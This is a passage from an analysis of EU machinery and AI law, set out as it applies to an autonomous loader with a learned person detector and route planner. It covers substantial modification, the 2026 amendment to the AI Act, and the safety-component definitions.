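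2. The original manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
3. It affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
4. It requires either new guards or protective devices that involve changing the safety control system, or extra measures for stability or mechanical strength.

The last condition suits traditional machines better than learned components, as these changes to the loader show.

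| Change | Substantial? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The manufacturer retrains the detector every winter, as planned | No | The manufacturer foresaw the change |
| The quarry raises the top speed from 10 to 20 km/h and has to add a longer-range scanner | Yes | An unplanned digital change requires a new protective device connected to the safety controls |
| The quarry fits a larger bucket and has to add a counterweight | Yes | The loader needs an extra measure to stay upright |
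| The quarry hires a firm to retrain the detector, which then misses more people at night | Probably not, if further retraining solves the problem | The remedy is neither a new protective device nor a measure for stability or strength |

In the second case, the loader's stopping distance rises from just under 2.8 m to about 9.4 m, so the old 4 m limit is clearly too short. In the last case, the loader looks and drives exactly as before, and the increase in risk appears only in tests. The definition could therefore leave out this less visible change.

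Some market surveillance authorities, which check products already on sale, wanted a simpler rule. The European Commission reported in 2021 that they considered a new conformity assessment necessary whenever an update affected safety and the original risk assessment had not foreseen it. That rule would have covered the retrained detector.

Other duties close part of the gap. A dealer or importer who changes a product in a way that might affect its compliance legally becomes its manufacturer, even if the fourth condition is not met. The same retraining could therefore have different legal consequences depending on whether the quarry or a dealer arranged it. The machine must also collect evidence of changes to its software, and a log of safety-software versions must remain available for five years after each upload. If the manufacturer retrains the detector every winter, an authority can use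 the log to find which version was running on the day of an accident.

Manufacturers remain responsible for the updates they plan. The Regulation counts foreseen digital modifications as part of a machine's lifetime, and protective measures have to address risks throughout that lifetime. But nobody can test a model before training it. Manufacturers could reasonably fix the acceptance tests in advance, for example by requiring each new version to find every person in a set of recorded encounters. Passing such a test can be weak evidence when the set contains only a few thousand encounters, as the earlier calculation for farm machines showed.

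### What the 2026 amendment changes

Lawmakers adopted the Machinery Regulation in 2023 expecting a second law to apply alongside it. CEMA told farm-machinery manufacturers that this coming law, which became the EU's AI Act of 2024, would treat self-evolving systems as high-risk and add requirements. The Act covers AI across many industries and sets requirements for high-risk systems on matters such as risk management, training data, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy.

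*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026, moves machinery from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I. Manufacturers of Section A products must apply the AI Act's high-risk requirements together with the product law. For Section B products, only a few articles of the AI Act apply directly, and the product law is meant to contain equivalent requirements. Lawmakers cited the specific nature of machinery and the possible overlap between the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation as reasons for the move.

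The Commission must therefore add the missing requirements to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are laws it adopts under powers from the European Parliament and the Council. These acts must reflect the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including those on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. They must apply by 2 August 2028. Parliament and the Council have two months to object to each act and can extend this by another two. To meet the deadline, the Commission would have to submit the last act by early June 2028, or by early April to allow for an extension.

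Unless the Commission acts early, these detailed requirements will start to apply up to 18 months after the Machinery Regulation does. The general requirements on control systems will apply during that time, but manufacturers won't yet know exactly what the machinery version of the data and accuracy rules will require.

Until the EU has machinery standards or common specifications for high-risk AI, the amendment gives systems that follow those recognised under the AI Act a presumption of conformity with the machinery requirements on high-risk AI. This can help only if such standards exist, and the EU gave their late preparation as a reason for postponing the AI Act's own high-risk rules. The presumption will also cover little until the delegated acts add the requirements. It would not show that the loader's brakes or stopping distance are adequate.

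Work on existing machinery standards was further along, and according to the European Commission, a review of around 670 of them was nearly complete in April 2026. The Commission plans to cite many of them again under the new law, with restrictions where they do not cover new requirements such as those on AI. A standard for the loader's conventional stopping function could then be cited again without giving any presumption of conformity for the loader's detector. Stakeholders at the meeting worried that existing standards would cover only part of the AI and cybersecurity requirements. Their concern is similar to de Koning's complaint that manufacturers can't tell which standards they have to meet.

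The amendment may also make it easier to gather evidence. It lets Member States permit real-world tests of high-risk AI in Section B products, provided that they first set up detailed rules and notify the Commission. A loader manufacturer could use such a test to record encounters with people in working quarries before selling the machine. The manufacturer would still need to protect those people by other means, since the test would measure how often the detector misses them.

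The choice between the two readings of "self-evolving" could also affect whether these new requirements apply. The European Union describes AI in a product as high-risk under the AI Act if it is a safety component and the product requires third-party assessment. On the narrow reading, the loader with an in-house frozen detector does not require that assessment, so the delegated acts might not apply to the detector, even though a person's life depends on it.

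### A learned planner outside the strictest rules

The amendment also changes the AI Act's definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure or malfunction endangers them. Recital 7, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the binding articles, says that the provider decides the intended purpose. It adds that AI intended only for purposes such as automation, convenience or better performance does not fulfil a safety function.

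The careless route planner from the discussion of usage levels steers the loader close to people and leaves the final stop to a conventional scanner. The manufacturer describes the planner's purpose as moving gravel efficiently, so it is not a safety component under the first test. The second test is less clear. If a software crash makes the planner swerve towards a worker, its failure has endangered someone. But if the planner chooses a route past the worker because that route is shortest, it is working as its developers built it, and the manufacturer can argue that nothing failed or malfunctioned.

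The planner can therefore cause an algorithmic failure that the definition may not cover. A similar problem led car makers to add ISO 21448 to ISO 26262. A court might interpret "failure" broadly enough to include a harmful route, and the binding definition takes precedence over the recital. Until then, whether the definition applies depends partly on how the manufacturer describes the planner.

The Machinery Regulation's own list leads to the same result more directly, because Part A covers only systems that ensure safety functions. The planner would therefore not need assessment by a notified body, even if it kept learning after sale. A manufacturer could rely on its own assessment to sell a planner that brings people in front of the scanner 1,000 times as often.

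Some rules still apply if the manufacturer calls the planner automation. The Machinery Regulation requires all control systems to prevent hazardous situations, and errors in their logic must not cause one. The loader's movement must take account of the risks in its working area. Its brakes must be adequate at every speed and on every slope the manufacturer allows, which would have been relevant to the haul truck that met a water cart at 40 km/h. If the planner keeps learning, it must also stay within its defined task and movement space. The risk assessment should include the extra encounters that the planner creates.

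If the machine is found not to conform, its manufacturer must correct, withdraw or recall it and, if it presents a risk, inform the authorities. These duties are substantial, but most depend on the manufacturer recognising the problem, and the planner can do a lot of harm before an authority asks to see the risk assessment. The planner also fails KAN's condition that the design reliably prevent learned decisions from affecting safety.

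### How the requirements deal with the three limits

For run-time failures, the Machinery Regulation requires protective devices to remain fully effective or give a stop command. The scanner can meet this requirement when its window gets dirty. The requirement is also right for a camera network facing low sun, but the network would need a monitor to meet it, and the available monitors miss too many failures.

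A humanoid robot poses a related problem because it needs power to balance. The Regulation allows a machine to stop with its motors powered if the work requires this and the control system monitors the stop. A standing robot could use that rule to stay upright while its balancing program works. But an emergency stop must not create additional risks, and a machine must be stable enough not to fall. If the balancing program fails, the robot might not meet these requirements whether its power is kept on or cut.

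The rule that errors in control logic must not lead to hazardous situations plausibly covers algorithmic failures, such as a detector missing a worker. No learned detector could comply with a literal reading of it. Under a general clause, however, if the state of the art makes an objective impossible to meet, the manufacturer must come as close to it as possible. The manufacturer probably could not use this clause to excuse a detector's misses on the haul road, where a conventional scanner works well. Its case would be stronger at the pile, but an authority could reply that light beams or a driver would protect people better.

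Another dispute is over how far other measures may replace a physical barrier. In April 2026, France told the Commission's expert group that a draft revision of ISO 12100 conflicts with the Regulation because it would allow alternatives to fixed or interlocked guards where such guards are impractical. According to the European Commission, some participants argued that physical guards should not be the only acceptable solution, while others put the Regulation's safety objectives first, but they agreed that the draft needed improvement. The dispute concerns guards around moving parts, not person detectors on loaders, but it is relevant to manufacturers that want to replace barriers with sensors.

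The law is hardest to apply to behaviour that comes from data. Manufacturers must establish the limits of each safety function in the risk assessment. The scanner's 4 m rule sets such a limit, but "stop for a person" does not. Authorities can request the source code or programming logic if they need it to check compliance. The European Union defines source code as software written so that people can understand it unambiguously. The detector's source code would show how the network multiplies its stored numbers, but not why those numbers lead the network to label one image "person" and another "gravel".

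The delegated acts should help, since the AI Act requires training data to be relevant and sufficiently representative for the intended purpose. An assessor could then ask the loader's manufacturer for its code and for evidence about the people in its training photographs. Someone would still have to decide, as the SMIRK team did, which people the detector must recognise.
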